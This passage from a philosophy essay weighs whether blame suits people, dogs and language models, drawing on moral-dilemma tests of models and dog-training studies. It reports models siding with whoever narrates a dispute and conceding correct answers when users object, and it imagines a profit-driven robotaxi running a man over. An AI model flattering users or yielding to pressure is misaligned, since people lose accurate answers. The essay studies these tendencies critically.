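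Both options in these dilemmas are defensible, so an unstable decision is not necessarily wrong. A person torn between them might also be swayed by the wording. Libert and colleagues therefore added versions in which everyone affected wanted the same option and every authority allowed it. A model that chooses that option in a share *c* of the runs scores 2*c* − 1, so guessing scores 0 and always choosing it scores 1.

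In the dilemma about data policies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.43, meaning it chose correctly about 72 percent of the time. It strongly favored answering the question directly, and in some runs it did so even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Half of the runs called for a direct answer and half for the link. If it got all the direct-answer runs right, it sent the link in only 43 percent of the runs that called for it.

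These runs are quite close to what Vargas's test calls for, since several wordings of the same case are surely relevantly similar situations. Vargas does not say whether 43 percent would be a suitable proportion. The scores also varied a great deal between dilemmas. On an overall measure from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the data policies. Vargas expects moral sensitivity to vary with the circumstances rather than to be a single general ability, so this variation is a smaller problem for the models than the fact that their decisions also vary when only the wording changes.

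Models may also be too sensitive to their audience. McGeer and Pettit think other people's expectations can help someone notice reasons, but a model may just agree with whoever is talking to it. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that in 45.3 percent of disputes, one model sided with the narrator whichever party told the story. A model that does this does not seem very sensitive to what happened between the two parties. Further training, in which the model scored its own moral arguments, made it more decisive but reduced this figure only to 44.0 percent. After the training, the model also accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often, in 7.5 percent of cases instead of 5.2.

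### Blame for what a machine does not want

None of these tests shows whether a model cares about anyone. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that an AI system can be blameworthy because of what it wants or fails to want, even if it has no feelings and cannot make moral judgments. The blame they have in mind is limited to judging an agent to be, say, cruel or ruthless because of what it did, and disapproving of its conduct. This kind of blame does not involve resentment or imply that the agent deserves punishment.

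Their main example is a pair of taxi drivers. Travis, a human, cares only about profit. One night he comes across a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping or turning around would cost him time, and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi that has learned to maximize profit, detects a man in the same position, and does the same thing for the same reason. Travis is plainly ruthless. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that Tesber is blameworthy too:

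1. An agent is blameworthy for an action if the action is explained by a desire for something bad, or by the lack of a desire for something good, where both are desires for a thing for its own sake. They take this principle from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder.
2. Tesber can have desires. On one theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one takes to be likely to bring it about. On another, it is to have a learning system that treats the thing as a reward. Tesber desires profit on both theories.
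3. Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people.
4. The lack of this desire explains why it ran the man over, since an engineer could easily have given Tesber the desire, and then it would have stopped.

The last step relies on the claim that an absence explains something only if the missing thing was a realistic possibility. A crop can fail because the rain did not come, but not because aliens failed to bring eternal life to Earth, even though that would also have saved the crop.

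On this account, a lack of moral sensitivity does not exempt an agent from blame. Tesber is blameworthy because it is indifferent to the man's life, just as attributionists would blame the psychopathic con man for his indifference to the widowers. Tesber is blameworthy whether or not disapproval would improve it, so the account explains blameworthiness without appealing to future benefits.

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that robots cannot be responsible because engineers gave them their goals, which makes them like manipulated people. Altehenger and colleagues answer that Travis would still be ruthless even if his ruthlessness came from a terrible childhood or an evil neuroscientist. His history might make it unfair to punish him, but it would not make "ruthless" a false description. This is a good answer for the limited kind of blame they defend, but it also brings that blame closer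 to Smart's dispraise, and Wolf complained that merely grading people leaves out the depth of real blame.

A further objection is that the account is too broad, because dogs and toddlers also lack a desire to avoid killing people. Altehenger and colleagues reply that biology prevents dogs and toddlers from having such a sophisticated desire, so its absence does not explain what they do. They add that it would not be very implausible to blame dogs and toddlers in this limited sense anyway.

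But their reply makes a machine's blameworthiness depend on how easily its makers could have built it differently. Suppose that one company nearly gave its taxis a goal of protecting pedestrians but dropped the idea to save a week's work, while another company's design could not have included such a goal. If a taxi from each company runs over a man, and the two taxis have identical goals and act for identical reasons, the reply implies that only the first company's taxi is blameworthy, even though the difference seems to be between the companies.

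The account may even apply to a thermostat. Suppose a thermostat learns by trial and error, is rewarded for lowering heating bills, and leaves an elderly tenant shivering at 14 degrees. Its designers could easily have rewarded it for keeping her warm. By the same four steps, the thermostat shows a lack of good will toward her. People who rejected Smart's theory because it applied to dogs are unlikely to prefer this account if it applies to thermostats.

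It is harder to tell whether language models have desires. Developers often train them by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and Altehenger and colleagues think that a game-playing program trained on a player's feedback desires positive feedback. A language model trained this way might therefore want approval, which would fit its tendency to side with whoever is telling the story. But if having a desire requires a working reward system, the model may have stopped wanting anything when its training ended, since its weights do not ordinarily change during a conversation. The theory that desires are dispositions to act avoids this problem, but it is unclear what that theory implies about a model that acts in opposite ways when the same facts are worded differently.

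## Influence through reasons and other ways of changing a system

Moral sensitivity is an ability, and a person who has it can be improved without exercising it. Suppose a manager keeps taking credit for his assistant's work. His colleagues could tell him that this is unfair to her, or they could slip a drug into his coffee that leaves him too listless to boast. In both cases he is equally capable of understanding fairness and the assistant gets her credit, but his colleagues are blaming him only if they speak to him. A defender of forward-looking blame can therefore require that blame improve its target by offering reasons. Drugs, resets and conditioning don't meet this condition because they bypass the target's reasoning.

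### The wrong sort of basis

The condition is partly an answer to Strawson's complaint that regulating behavior is not "the right sort of basis" for blame. He thinks optimists, who defend blame by appealing to its effects, have forgotten the attitudes that blame expresses, which rest on a demand that people show one another some goodwill.

His account of forgiveness helps explain what is missing when someone merely behaves better. A man who asks for forgiveness admits that others could properly resent the attitude behind his action, and repudiates that attitude for the future. To forgive him is to accept the repudiation and give up the resentment. The drugged manager has stopped boasting but has not repudiated the attitude behind it, so his assistant has no repudiation to accept.

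The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel made a similar complaint about punishment in the nineteenth century. He compared deterring people with threats to "raising one's stick at a dog". McTaggart (1901), in *Studies in Hegelian Cosmology*, explains that Hegel accepted that punishment may deter or improve people, and counted this as an additional advantage. But Hegel thought that punishment should above all treat the criminal as someone who could be moral, however immoral he is now, and should help him realize that potential.

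Bringing someone's morality to life is a future benefit, so a forward-looking theorist can accept much of Hegel's complaint. Jean Hampton's 1984 theory of punishment as moral education has a similar aim. *Hampton's Educational Theory* (Pomona College, 2024) explains that, for Hampton, punishment must get wrongdoers to reflect on the moral reasons for a law, so that they reject the crime for those reasons and not just to avoid pain. Deterrence works on both humans and other animals, but humans can also understand why someone has put a barrier in their way. For example, a fence keeps both sheep and hikers out of a field, but the hikers can also read a sign saying that lapwings are nesting there.

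Jefferson replies to Strawsonian critics that we look at what someone did, and why, to determine whether he acted with ill will, and then at the effects on relationships and moral agency to determine how others should react. The past therefore matters on this account, though a critic can still say that the ill will itself makes resentment appropriate.

McGeer (2014) reads Strawson himself as a consequentialist, an interpretation that Jefferson calls controversial. It has some support in Strawson's remark that if people could choose whether to keep the reactive attitudes, they could choose rationally only by weighing the gains and losses to human life. But he doesn't believe they have this choice. Even on McGeer's reading, Smart's schoolmaster would be appealing to the wrong benefit, because Strawson has in mind a richer human life, which is a much broader benefit than well-regulated behavior.

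### Tests for influence through reasons

Anyone who shouts at a child can claim to be giving the child a reason. A defender could check such claims with three tests:

- The content test: the effect depends on what the speaker says, so that different words, spoken just as loudly and angrily, would have a different effect.
- The rejection test: the target can assess what the speaker says, and can carry on as before if it seems mistaken.
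- The quality test: a bad argument works less well than a good one.

Suppose Priya tells her flatmate Tom, "You played the drums until two, and I had an exam at eight." Tom is sorry and stops playing at night. Her rebuke would have had less effect if she had only had a dentist's appointment at four in the afternoon. If Tom had been away that night and the noise had come from upstairs, he could have said so and ignored her. The rebuke passes all three tests. If she had only screamed that he was a disgrace, he would have had little to assess.

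Threats pass too. If Priya says she will sell the drums the next time Tom wakes her, the content matters, since he would not care if she threatened to sell his old socks. He can also decide that she is bluffing, and a threat works less well if it is not credible. This is a problem for the defender because Hegel's stick is a threat. The defender needs to add an independence test, which requires that the reason counted against the act before anyone objected to it. Priya's exam was a reason for quiet whether or not she complained, but losing the drums became a reason only when she threatened to sell them.

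The independence test also explains what was wrong with the psychopathic con man's reform. The widowers' houses had always been a reason against fraud, but that reason played no part in his switch to honest insurance.

Advertising can influence people both through reasons and in other ways. An advertisement for an electronic drum kit might say that the neighbors can't hear it, which is a reason for Tom to buy one and a claim he can check. Showing a famous drummer for the twentieth time in the same advertisement may work just by making the brand familiar, in which case a different slogan would work as well. The tests therefore apply to each effect of a message rather than to the message as a whole. If a parent asks Jane how she would like it if someone kicked her, and also takes away half an hour of computer games, the question passes the tests but the loss of game time fails the independence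 test.

Conditioning usually fails the rejection test. A man who eats oysters the night before he comes down with flu may feel sick at the sight of them for years, even after his doctor convinces him that the oysters were harmless. The thermostat with the speech classifier passes only the content test, because it responds the same way to fair and unfair complaints.

The quality test can be scored as *g* − *b*, where *g* is the chance that the target improves after a good argument and *b* is the chance after a bad argument from the same person in the same tone. The difference measures how much the quality of the argument matters. If Tom keeps quiet on 70 percent of nights after a good argument and 20 percent after a bad one, the score is 0.5. A flatmate who is terrified of Priya might keep quiet on 95 percent of nights after either, which gives 0. Someone who ignores everybody also scores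 0, so the score measures the influence of reasons, not how well blame works.

### The pill against violence

The legal philosopher Herbert Morris objected to theories that justify punishment as rehabilitation, because they would also permit "the giving of an evil-tasting pill" that made an offender averse to violence. The pill is a problem for forward-looking theories of blame too, since it might improve behavior more reliably than any rebuke. It fails every test for influence through reasons, because it gives the offender no reason to assess.

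The pill and a telling-off do not necessarily differ in how strongly they work, or in whether they leave the offender free to offend again. A public humiliation can leave some people unable to repeat what they did, and a weaker pill might cause an aversion that a determined offender could overcome.

Influence through reasons and influence through the pill differ in what the new behavior responds to. Suppose the pill makes Carl feel sick at the thought of hitting anyone. A year later he sees a man dragging a screaming child into a van and can't bring himself to use force. If Carl had given up fighting because he saw what it did to people, the same concern would have moved him to protect the child. This gives even a theorist who cares only about results some reason to prefer influence through reasons, though not a decisive one. If a town only wants fewer fights outside its pubs, the pill may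 do more good, and the theorist then has to say why it matters how the pill works.

Philosophers have also imagined treatments that are harder to classify, such as a hallucination that makes a criminal vividly aware of what his victim felt. The hallucination has content, and the victim's terror was already a reason against the crime. But the treatment would work equally well if the technicians invented a terror that the victim never felt, and the criminal would have no way to tell. A victim who describes the attack to him in person can at least answer his questions.

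Another imaginary treatment is brain surgery that gives Carl the willpower to act on values he already holds. The surgery doesn't offer him a reason, but it doesn't bypass his reasons either, since it helps them take effect, just as glasses help a man who wants to read. Even if Carl welcomes the surgery, it isn't blame, but it shows that a method can fail the tests without resembling a raised stick.

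### Reasons as causes

A determinist may object that the distinction is an illusion. Priya's words made Tom's eardrums vibrate, which changed his brain, which changed what he did. The pill also changes a brain. If earlier events cause everything, offering someone a reason is just another way of producing an effect.

The defender can agree that reasons work as causes, because the tests are about what the effect depends on. Typing 7 × 8 into a calculator causes it to display 56, and dropping the calculator might do the same. Both processes are fully physical, but only the first depends on the calculation, since typing 7 × 9 would have produced 63. In the same way, the effect of Priya's rebuke depends on whether Tom's drumming really disturbed her before an exam.

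Strawson's optimist makes the compatible point that people often know just what they are doing, and that the reasons they think they have for doing it are often their real reasons and not rationalizations. Determinism does not imply that any of this is false. The calculator, though, depends on arithmetic without understanding any, so a system could pass the content and quality tests in a narrow field and still lack much of what people expect of someone they blame.

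### Fear and shame

A more practical objection is that blame seldom works as Priya's rebuke does, and that people change because they hate having others angry with them. Jefferson says that the emotion in blame helps develop moral agency by making bad acts seem more undesirable. Gogoshin reaches a similar but much less favorable conclusion, that blame directly affects only behavior, by making wrongdoing unpleasant. If either is right, much blame seems to work more like Hegel's stick than like Priya's rebuke.

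Unlike the aversion to oysters, shame and guilt sometimes respond to evidence. Suppose a nurse feels guilty because she thinks she gave a patient the wrong dose. When the pharmacist shows her that the dose was right, her guilt normally fades, because it depended on her belief that she had made a mistake. Guilt of this kind can pass the tests. If she still felt sick with guilt a month later, though she no longer believed she had made a mistake, her guilt would have become more like the aversion to oysters.

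Fear is harder to defend, but it may later give way to another motive. Vargas argues that people often begin to follow a norm because of outside pressure and later follow it for its own sake. A dog walker may start cleaning up after her dog to avoid a fine and keep doing so when no warden is around. This shows that she no longer needs the threat of a fine, but not that she has grasped the reason for the norm. If she now cleans up because she thinks of children playing on the grass, she is acting on that reason. If she bags droppings even in a forest where nobody goes, she may only have acquired a habit.

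Anger might also get someone's attention so that a reason can persuade them, as with the man absorbed in the match at the sports bar. The tests suggest a way to check this. If anger mainly gets attention, a good argument made angrily should work much better than a bad one made angrily, whereas the two should work about equally well if anger mainly frightens people. Hampton's theory needs the same kind of evidence because, according to an objection in Pomona College's notes, it does not show how punishment would teach anyone anything.

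The defender may still have to give up some of what people now call blame. Screaming at a waiter until he cries may make him more careful, but on this view the improvement does not justify the screaming. Many people would readily accept that, but they may be more reluctant to say the same of a cold stare that stops a teenager from mocking his grandmother, if the stare works only by making him uncomfortable.

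### Ways of changing a language model

Every method of training a language model changes its weights, just as both arguments and pills change a person's brain. So the methods have to be classified by what produces the change:

| Method | What happens | Can the model reject the reason? | Does a better argument work better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument in conversation | The user's words become part of the text from which the model computes its next answer | Yes, it can reply that the user is mistaken | Sometimes |
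| Training on written explanations | Training makes the explanations, and text like them, more probable | Not during training | Not in the training step, but perhaps in later use |
| Reward training | Training makes answers with high scores more probable | No, because a score gives no reason | No |
| Direct changes to weights or activations | Engineers alter the model's weights, or the numbers it computes while processing a text | No | No, because there is no argument |

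Direct changes come closest to Morris's pill. For example, engineers can make a model more likely to refuse requests by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, the values it computes as it processes a text. Reward training is more like conditioning, because a high score changes the model in the same way whether the rater gave it for a good reason or by mistake.

Training on explanations is the puzzling case, because the text consists of reasons but training changes the weights without assessing them. In the usual method, a model gives each possible next piece of text a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If the piece that comes next had probability *p*, training pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − *p*. A piece with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, while one at 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. So training pushes a model harder toward text it gave a lower probability.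 People, by contrast, usually resist claims they find incredible. The comparison is imperfect, because a sentence can be unexpected and true, but a sound argument and a fallacy get the same push if the model gave them equal probabilities.

The explanations may still make a difference later. Suppose developers train one model on 500 examples of refusing to reveal a home address. It might learn to refuse every question about addresses, even where city hall is. A second model is also trained on the explanation that a stranger could use a home address to find someone who is hiding from him. If it then gives directions to city hall but withholds the address of a women's shelter, the explanation has helped it apply the rule sensibly. The developers would need a third model to find out whether the quality of the reason mattered, one trained on equally long but silly explanations, such as that home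 addresses are unlucky. If the third model did just as well, the second would have benefited from something other than the reason.

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. For example, Anthropic asks Claude to generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The constitution still includes firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

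This reason passes the independence test, since flawed values would be dangerous even if Anthropic had never mentioned them. But Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, which changes the weights whether or not Claude would find the explanation convincing. If a model's values may be flawed, its rejection of an argument for oversight may be flawed too, so developers have grounds not to make oversight depend on its agreement. Parents do something similar when they explain to a four-year-old why she must not run into the road and hold her hand anyway. The explanation may be useful to her later, but for now holding her hand is mainly what keeps her safe.

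### Argument and pressure

A language model can at least disagree in conversation. Suppose a user asks how many days there are from March 3 to April 2, and the model wrongly says 29. The user replies that March 31 is 28 days after March 3 and April 2 is two days after that, and the model corrects its answer to 30. It might have followed the argument, or it might have given in because the user objected.

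To tell whether a model responds to reasons or just gives in when challenged, one has to see what it does when the user is wrong. Suppose one model corrects 80 percent of its wrong answers after a good argument and abandons 15 percent of its right answers after a bad one, while another corrects 95 percent and abandons 90 percent. The gap between the two rates is 65 percentage points for the first model and only 5 for the second, which gives in to almost any objection. A user who objects only to real mistakes will still think the second model listens better, because that user sees only how often each model corrects its wrong answers.

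Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because a model may give up its wrong answers more easily if it is less sure of them. A better test would use the same wrong answer and change only the argument. One user could count the days correctly, another could say the answer must be 30 because April is an even-numbered month, and a third could just write "that's wrong." If the bare complaint led the model to correct wrong answers but not to abandon right ones, the model would be rechecking its calculation rather than following an argument or giving in to pressure. People often respond to "are you sure?" in the same way.

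Claude Sonnet 4.6 was sensitive to the cost of the support plan, which suggests that models respond to content. Other results look more like deference. For example, one model tended to side with whoever told the story. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing contest, the models did better work when they were told to try hard, but not when they had the prospect of an outcome they preferred.

The grid-world experiments raise a further difficulty, because a model can pass the content test and fail the quality test in the same step. The models responded to content, since their actions followed reasoning borrowed from other decisions, but that reasoning gave them no good reason to act as they did in the new situation.

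People also sometimes respond to who is speaking rather than to the quality of the argument, especially when the speaker is their boss. An employee may accept a bad argument from his boss in a meeting but recognize its flaws when a junior colleague makes it. We don't conclude from this that he can't respond to reasons. However, he can usually return to his own opinion after the meeting, and if the argument was about his conduct, he can dispute the blame the next day. When a language model gives in, its mistaken concession becomes part of the text it uses to compute its next answer, which may make a further concession more likely.

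## Animal training

Training a dog is a useful middle case between adjusting a machine and blaming a person. A dog cannot assess an argument, but it learns from people, lives with them for years and seems to mind when they are angry. Owners scold dogs much as they scold children, and many believe their dogs feel guilty afterwards.

### What a dog can learn

Trainers rely mainly on the link between an act and its consequence. They can give a dog a treat when it sits, which psychologists call positive reinforcement, or do something unpleasant when it jumps up, which is positive punishment. "Positive" here means that the trainer adds something. *Improving dog training methods* (Vieira de Castro, Araújo and colleagues, 2021) counts yelling at the dog and jerking its leash as positive punishment. A dog can also learn to associate a word with what usually follows it, so if a slap regularly comes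 after "no", the dog starts to react to "no" alone.

Dogs can learn prohibitions too, but they seem to tie them closely to the situation. In *Generalize or Personalize*, Hertel, Kaminski and Tomasello (2014) let 39 dogs choose between two dishes of food. Without a prohibition, the dogs took the nearer dish in 3.1 of 4 trials on average. An experimenter then stood over that dish and said "This is mine!" in a firm voice. While she stayed there, the average fell to 1.3. When she left the room for five seconds and came back, it was 1.9, and when someone else came back in her place, it was 2.3.

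The dogs still took the near dish less often than when nobody had forbidden it, so they had not forgotten the prohibition altogether. But food still belongs to its owner when she steps outside, and a dog that understood this would have had the same reason to leave the dish alone in all three cases. Perhaps the dogs thought she had given the food up. Children of two or three, by contrast, treat the rules of a new game as applying to everyone and correct other players who break them.

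Dogs may expect one another to keep to rules. Delon reports an argument by the philosopher Dorna Behdadi that dogs at play take part in a practice with norms and can acknowledge breaking them. A dog that has bitten too hard might bow before the game goes on. The bow could be something like an apology, or it could just signal that the dog still wants to play. Herdt (2023) argues cautiously in *Responsible Agency* that dogs are aware of social expectations and anticipate the reaction when they violate them, but show no clear sign of identifying with the norms. Similarly, a driver who slows down only for speed cameras anticipates a penalty but doesn't identify with the speed limit.

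### The guilty look

The best-known evidence that dogs know when they have done wrong is the "guilty look", in which the dog lowers its head, flattens its ears and avoids its owner's eyes. Horowitz (2009), in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"*, tested whether the look shows that a dog knows it has misbehaved. In videotaped trials with 14 dogs, the owner forbade the dog to eat a treat and left the room. Either the dog then ate the treat or the experimenter took it away. Horowitz also varied what the owners believed had happened, so some of them scolded a dog that had done nothing wrong.

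The dogs looked just as guilty whether or not they had eaten the treat. They looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, and scolding had a stronger effect on dogs that had obeyed. These results fit better with the look being a fearful or appeasing response to an angry owner than with it expressing knowledge of a misdeed. The obedient dogs may have reacted more strongly because the scolding surprised them. If so, the disobedient dogs may have expected trouble, which would mean they remembered something about what they had done or what usually follows it.

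Owners often say that their dog looks guilty before they have found anything wrong. Hecht and colleagues (2012) tested this and concluded that owners could not tell from the dog's greeting alone whether it had eaten forbidden food. Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look'*, ran a larger test with 96 dogs. Either the dog ate the forbidden food or an experimenter removed it, and in half of each group the experimenter put food back before the owner returned. The owners watched their dogs for ten seconds without speaking to them, then guessed whether they had eaten the food. Of the 48 owners whose dogs had eaten it, 26 said so, and 26 of the other 48 wrongly said that their dogs had eaten it.

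These experiments test only the guilty look, and a dog might register a misdeed without showing it. The experimenter's presence may also have distracted the dogs from the owner's command. Still, the look is poor evidence of guilt, and it can mislead an owner about what scolding achieves. Suppose a man comes home at six and shouts at his dog about a cushion it tore up at noon. The dog cowers, so he thinks it has learned its lesson, but it may only have learned to dread his return. He could tell a child that he was angry about the cushion, but he has no comparable way to tell the dog which act he means.

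A forward-looking theorist therefore has a good reason not to blame dogs for what they did hours ago. That reason doesn't apply to a dog caught in the act, such as Campbell's, which still had the chops in its mouth.

### Rewards, shocks and scolding

If rewards train dogs better than scolding does, a forward-looking theory might not recommend blaming dogs even when the owner's timing is perfect. Most of the evidence suggests that rewards do work better, though little of it is about scolding. Vieira de Castro and colleagues counted nine earlier studies of dogs and horses that compared reward with unpleasant methods. Five suggested that rewards work better, one suggested the opposite, and three found no difference.

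China, Mills and Cooper (2020), in *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars*, studied 63 dogs with problems such as chasing sheep or not coming when called. Trainers nominated by collar manufacturers worked with two groups of 21, one with electric shock collars and one without. Other trainers, who relied mainly on food rewards, worked with the remaining 21. The dogs had up to 150 minutes of training over five days. The reward group came at the first command 82.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.0 percent for the shock group and 72.4 percent for the group with the same trainers but no shocks. The groups did not differ significantly in how often dogs disobeyed altogether.

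The first two groups are easier to compare, and the shocks brought no benefit there. The reward group's advantage is harder to interpret because that group had its own trainers and trained in spring instead of winter. *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods* (Johnson and Wynne, 2024) also cites critics who complain that nobody measured the dogs' behavior before training began.

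Johnson and Wynne themselves got the opposite result. They randomly assigned dogs that loved to chase a fast-moving lure to training with shocks or with food, and used the same two trainers throughout. The signal to stop was "banana", a word the dogs were unlikely to know. All six dogs in the final shock group stopped chasing within two sessions and held back in three later tests, though their results were mixed in a new arena with a new lure. None of the 11 dogs in the two food groups held back from the moving lure in any test.

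DeLeeuw and Williams (2026), in *Professional dog trainers' perspectives on training methods*, describe this as the only published randomized controlled trial to compare the approaches. They point out, however, that it was small, that the shock group had an extra session with the lure, and that nobody checked whether food was the reward these dogs wanted most. The dogs may have found a treat in a bowl much less rewarding than a chase. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that rewards are best for every task.

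Unpleasant methods can also harm animals. All the dogs that received shocks in Johnson and Wynne's trial yelped, although the researchers saw few other signs of distress. In *Does training method matter?* (2020), Vieira de Castro and others compared 92 pet dogs at ordinary training schools and found poorer welfare among those whose trainers used aversive methods. According to *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks*, the dogs in the most aversive group showed more stress during training, had more of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva afterwards, and were more pessimistic in a test. In such tests, a dog learns that a bowl in one place holds food and a bowl in another is empty, and researchers then see how eagerly it approaches a bowl in between. Because owners had chosen the schools, the groups may have differed from the start.

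The evidence on stress is mixed. Cooper, Cracknell and colleagues (2014), in *The Welfare Consequences and Efficacy of Training Pet Dogs*, studied the same 63 dogs as China and colleagues. According to Johnson and Wynne, the shock group yawned more, but the reward group had the highest salivary cortisol during the study.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an angry voice. A scolding is milder than a shock and less precise, since a collar can deliver a shock at the moment the dog touches the lure. The case that scolding is worse than reward is therefore reasonable but indirect.

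### If rewards work better

If rewards train dogs better than scolding does and hurt them less, a forward-looking theorist can say that nobody ought to scold a dog, without mentioning any ability that dogs lack. The theory then no longer seems to recommend scolding pets. But this changes the theory slightly, because likely improvement is no longer enough to justify blame, which must also do better than the alternatives.

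The defense also works only for some tasks. If a terrier is chasing a ball toward a busy road and only a furious "No!" will stop it, the theory implies that the owner should shout. She should, but she need not think that the terrier has done anything wrong. And if a study found that scolding works best on terriers, nobody would conclude that terriers are blameworthy.

Comparing blame with rewards also fails to distinguish dogs from people. Suppose Marcus keeps eating his flatmate's food, and a bar of chocolate every Friday would stop him more reliably than any reproach. The theorist may advise his flatmate to buy the chocolate, but she could still properly blame Marcus, and she might resent having to bribe him. If the only objection to blaming the dog is that treats work better, the same objection applies to blaming Marcus.

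An owner who scolds a dog when a treat would have worked is using a poor method and may be unkind. That is a different mistake from accusing someone who cannot be guilty. Evidence about training can show that scolding dogs is a bad idea, but it doesn't explain why dogs are not appropriate targets of blame.

### Dogs and children

Delon offers an explanation based partly on how dogs and children develop. People may scold both for fighting in the park, and neither is fully responsible. But children, unlike dogs, normally become moral agents. They need adults to bring them into the practice of holding one another to account, so the standards adults apply to them reflect the moral agents they are starting to become.

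In Herdt's example, a toddler called Ace hits Spot, the family dog, on the nose, and Spot yelps. At first Ace may grasp only that hitting Spot displeases his mother. By showing her displeasure in a softened form, she invites him to see himself as someone who doesn't hit dogs. Adults hold children responsible before children can hold themselves responsible, and Herdt thinks this is how children learn to do so. If Spot had bitten Ace, Ace's mother might have shouted at the dog just as loudly, but she could not have invited Spot to see himself as someone who doesn't bite.

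This suits a forward-looking theory like Jefferson's, which aims to develop moral agency. But what a child can understand now matters too, as well as what she will become. If a terminally ill five-year-old snatches a toy from her brother, her parents may still tell her that it was unkind. They would not be treating her like a dog, because she can already understand a little of what they mean.

Delon gives other reasons for not holding animals responsible. To hold someone responsible is to demand something of them, and a demand makes sense only if they can understand it. Holding a person with an addiction responsible can help them, since taking responsibility may be part of recovery, but holding an animal responsible does not help it in this way. It could also do harm, because farmers already regard wolves and coyotes as a nuisance, and people who came to see them as wicked might treat them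 worse.

### Moral motives without responsibility

The philosopher Mark Rowlands agrees that dogs are not responsible, but he thinks they can act morally. In *Good Dog?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, he describes two large dogs, Nina and Tess, that patiently tolerated his baby son's kicks and daily pokes in the eye. He also describes a dog in Chile that ran through motorway traffic to drag an unconscious companion to the roadside. Rowlands thinks such animals act out of concern for others. The Chilean case resembles that of the cat that rescued her kittens from the fire.

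The usual objection is that a moral motive is one that a creature ought to act on or resist, which implies that the creature can control it. Philosophers often explain this control as the ability to step back and examine one's motives, which dogs presumably lack. Rowlands replies that examining a motive gives someone control over it only if they also control the examination, and that control would need explaining too. He also argues that "ought" doesn't always imply control. A smoker who cannot quit still ought to quit if he wants to live long. In a similar sense, the Chilean dog ought to have helped its companion because helping was good, whether or not it could have done anything else.

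If this is right, a dog can have moral motives without being a fit target of blame. Rowlands notes that when people destroy a dog that has killed a child, they usually justify it by safety, not blame. Medieval courts, however, treated animals as blameworthy. Herdt recounts the case of Verray, a pig that was accused of murdering a girl, according to French legal records from 1444. Rowlands's view does not support such trials.

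Delon doubts that moral motives can be separated so easily from responsibility. If the Chilean dog acted from real concern, it showed good will. That is enough for responsibility on theories like Nomy Arpaly's, even if the dog, like Huck Finn, never thought its action was right. Rowlands must then either accept that some animals are responsible or admit that their motives are less fully moral than he claimed.

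Delon responds by distinguishing between judging an animal's character and holding it to account. People can call the Chilean dog brave, and perhaps call another dog mean, without demanding that either answer for what it did. Delon worries that people slip from one to the other without noticing. The distinction still helps a forward-looking theorist, who can let a dog's good or bad qualities guide its training without supposing that the dog owes anyone an explanation. It is harder to accept for anyone who thinks that blaming a person is only judging their character.

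### Hearne's view of training

Vicki Hearne, a poet and philosopher who trained dogs and horses, would have found this picture of training too simple. In her 1986 book *Adam's Task*, she defended the moral language trainers use when they call a dog honest or say it takes its work seriously. She thought this language helped make trainers good, and that scientists who avoided it understood animals less well. In her view, commands create obligations on both sides. A handler has to earn the right to give them, partly by paying attention to what the dog tells her. When they follow a scent, for instance, she must trust the dog's nose over her own guess.

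Hearne admired William Koehler, whose methods included severe corrections, and she thought a firm correction could show more respect than pleading or bribery. She saw correction as part of a relationship in which the dog had work to do and could do it well or badly. Her view is close to what Strawson says about people, and it challenges the assumption that training always involves the objective attitude.

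Hearne's view is most convincing as a description of what long cooperation is like. Delon, too, allows that the trust and affection between people and their companion animals might make some accountability reasonable. But the success of Hearne's approach would not prove that dogs are responsible. A trainer who believes her dog is honest may watch it more closely and correct it more consistently, which would help even if the belief were false. Inferring responsibility from good results is the mistake Neil Levy warned against. The studies of rewards also count against severe corrections as a general method, although they measured obedience to simple commands and not the partnership Hearne had in mind.

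Even if a handler and her dog have obligations to each other, those obligations need not be the same. If she corrects the dog in anger, she can later realize that the correction was unfair and resolve to do better. The dog may forgive her, in some sense, but it cannot tell her that she was unfair or consider whether it deserved the correction.

### The dog and the language model

A language model can do much of what a dog cannot, and lacks, or may lack, much of what a dog has:

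| Ability | Dog | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from consequences | Yes, and the effect can last for years | Yes in reward training, but a correction in conversation usually doesn't last |
| Feeling | Yelps, shows fear and has measurable stress responses | Can write about feelings, but it is an open question whether it has any |
| Lasting bond | Knows its owner and seeks her company | Ordinarily starts each conversation afresh, unless the system supplies stored notes |
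| Explicit rules | Learns what to do, but cannot state a rule | Can state a rule, explain it and suggest exceptions |
| Applying a rule in a new situation | Often drops a prohibition when the person who gave it leaves | Can apply a written rule with nobody present, but a change of wording may change what it does |
| Identifying its own misdeed | The guilty look follows the scolding, whatever the dog did | Can find an error in the text before it, but may also admit to one it didn't make |

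The last row shows an odd similarity between dogs and language models. An innocent dog cowers when its owner is angry, and a language model may apologize for a correct answer when a user objects. Both responses look like guilt, so the person who complains can easily mistake them for an admission.

Language matters because, as Herdt argues, it lets people put a reaction into words and then ask whether it is justified. Other social animals get angry when a companion breaks an expectation, but there is no evidence that they wonder whether their anger is fair. A language model can at least produce the arguments on each side of that question, but it may have no stake in the answer. A dog wants its owner's affection and can lose it, while a model may lose nothing when a user is disappointed in it.

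A theory of blame that required only feeling and attachment would count dogs as fit targets, and one that required only explicit rules would count language models. Requiring both sets of abilities excludes dogs and language models, but having both is not enough if they aren't connected. Suppose a company sells a dog collar that contains a language model. A dog wearing the collar eats its owner's lunch, and she shouts at it. The collar detects that the dog is cowering and announces that it was wrong to take food that belonged to her. The dog is really afraid, and the sentence correctly states why taking the food was wrong. Yet nobody has apologized, because the dog doesn't understand the sentence and its fear isn't about having wronged her.

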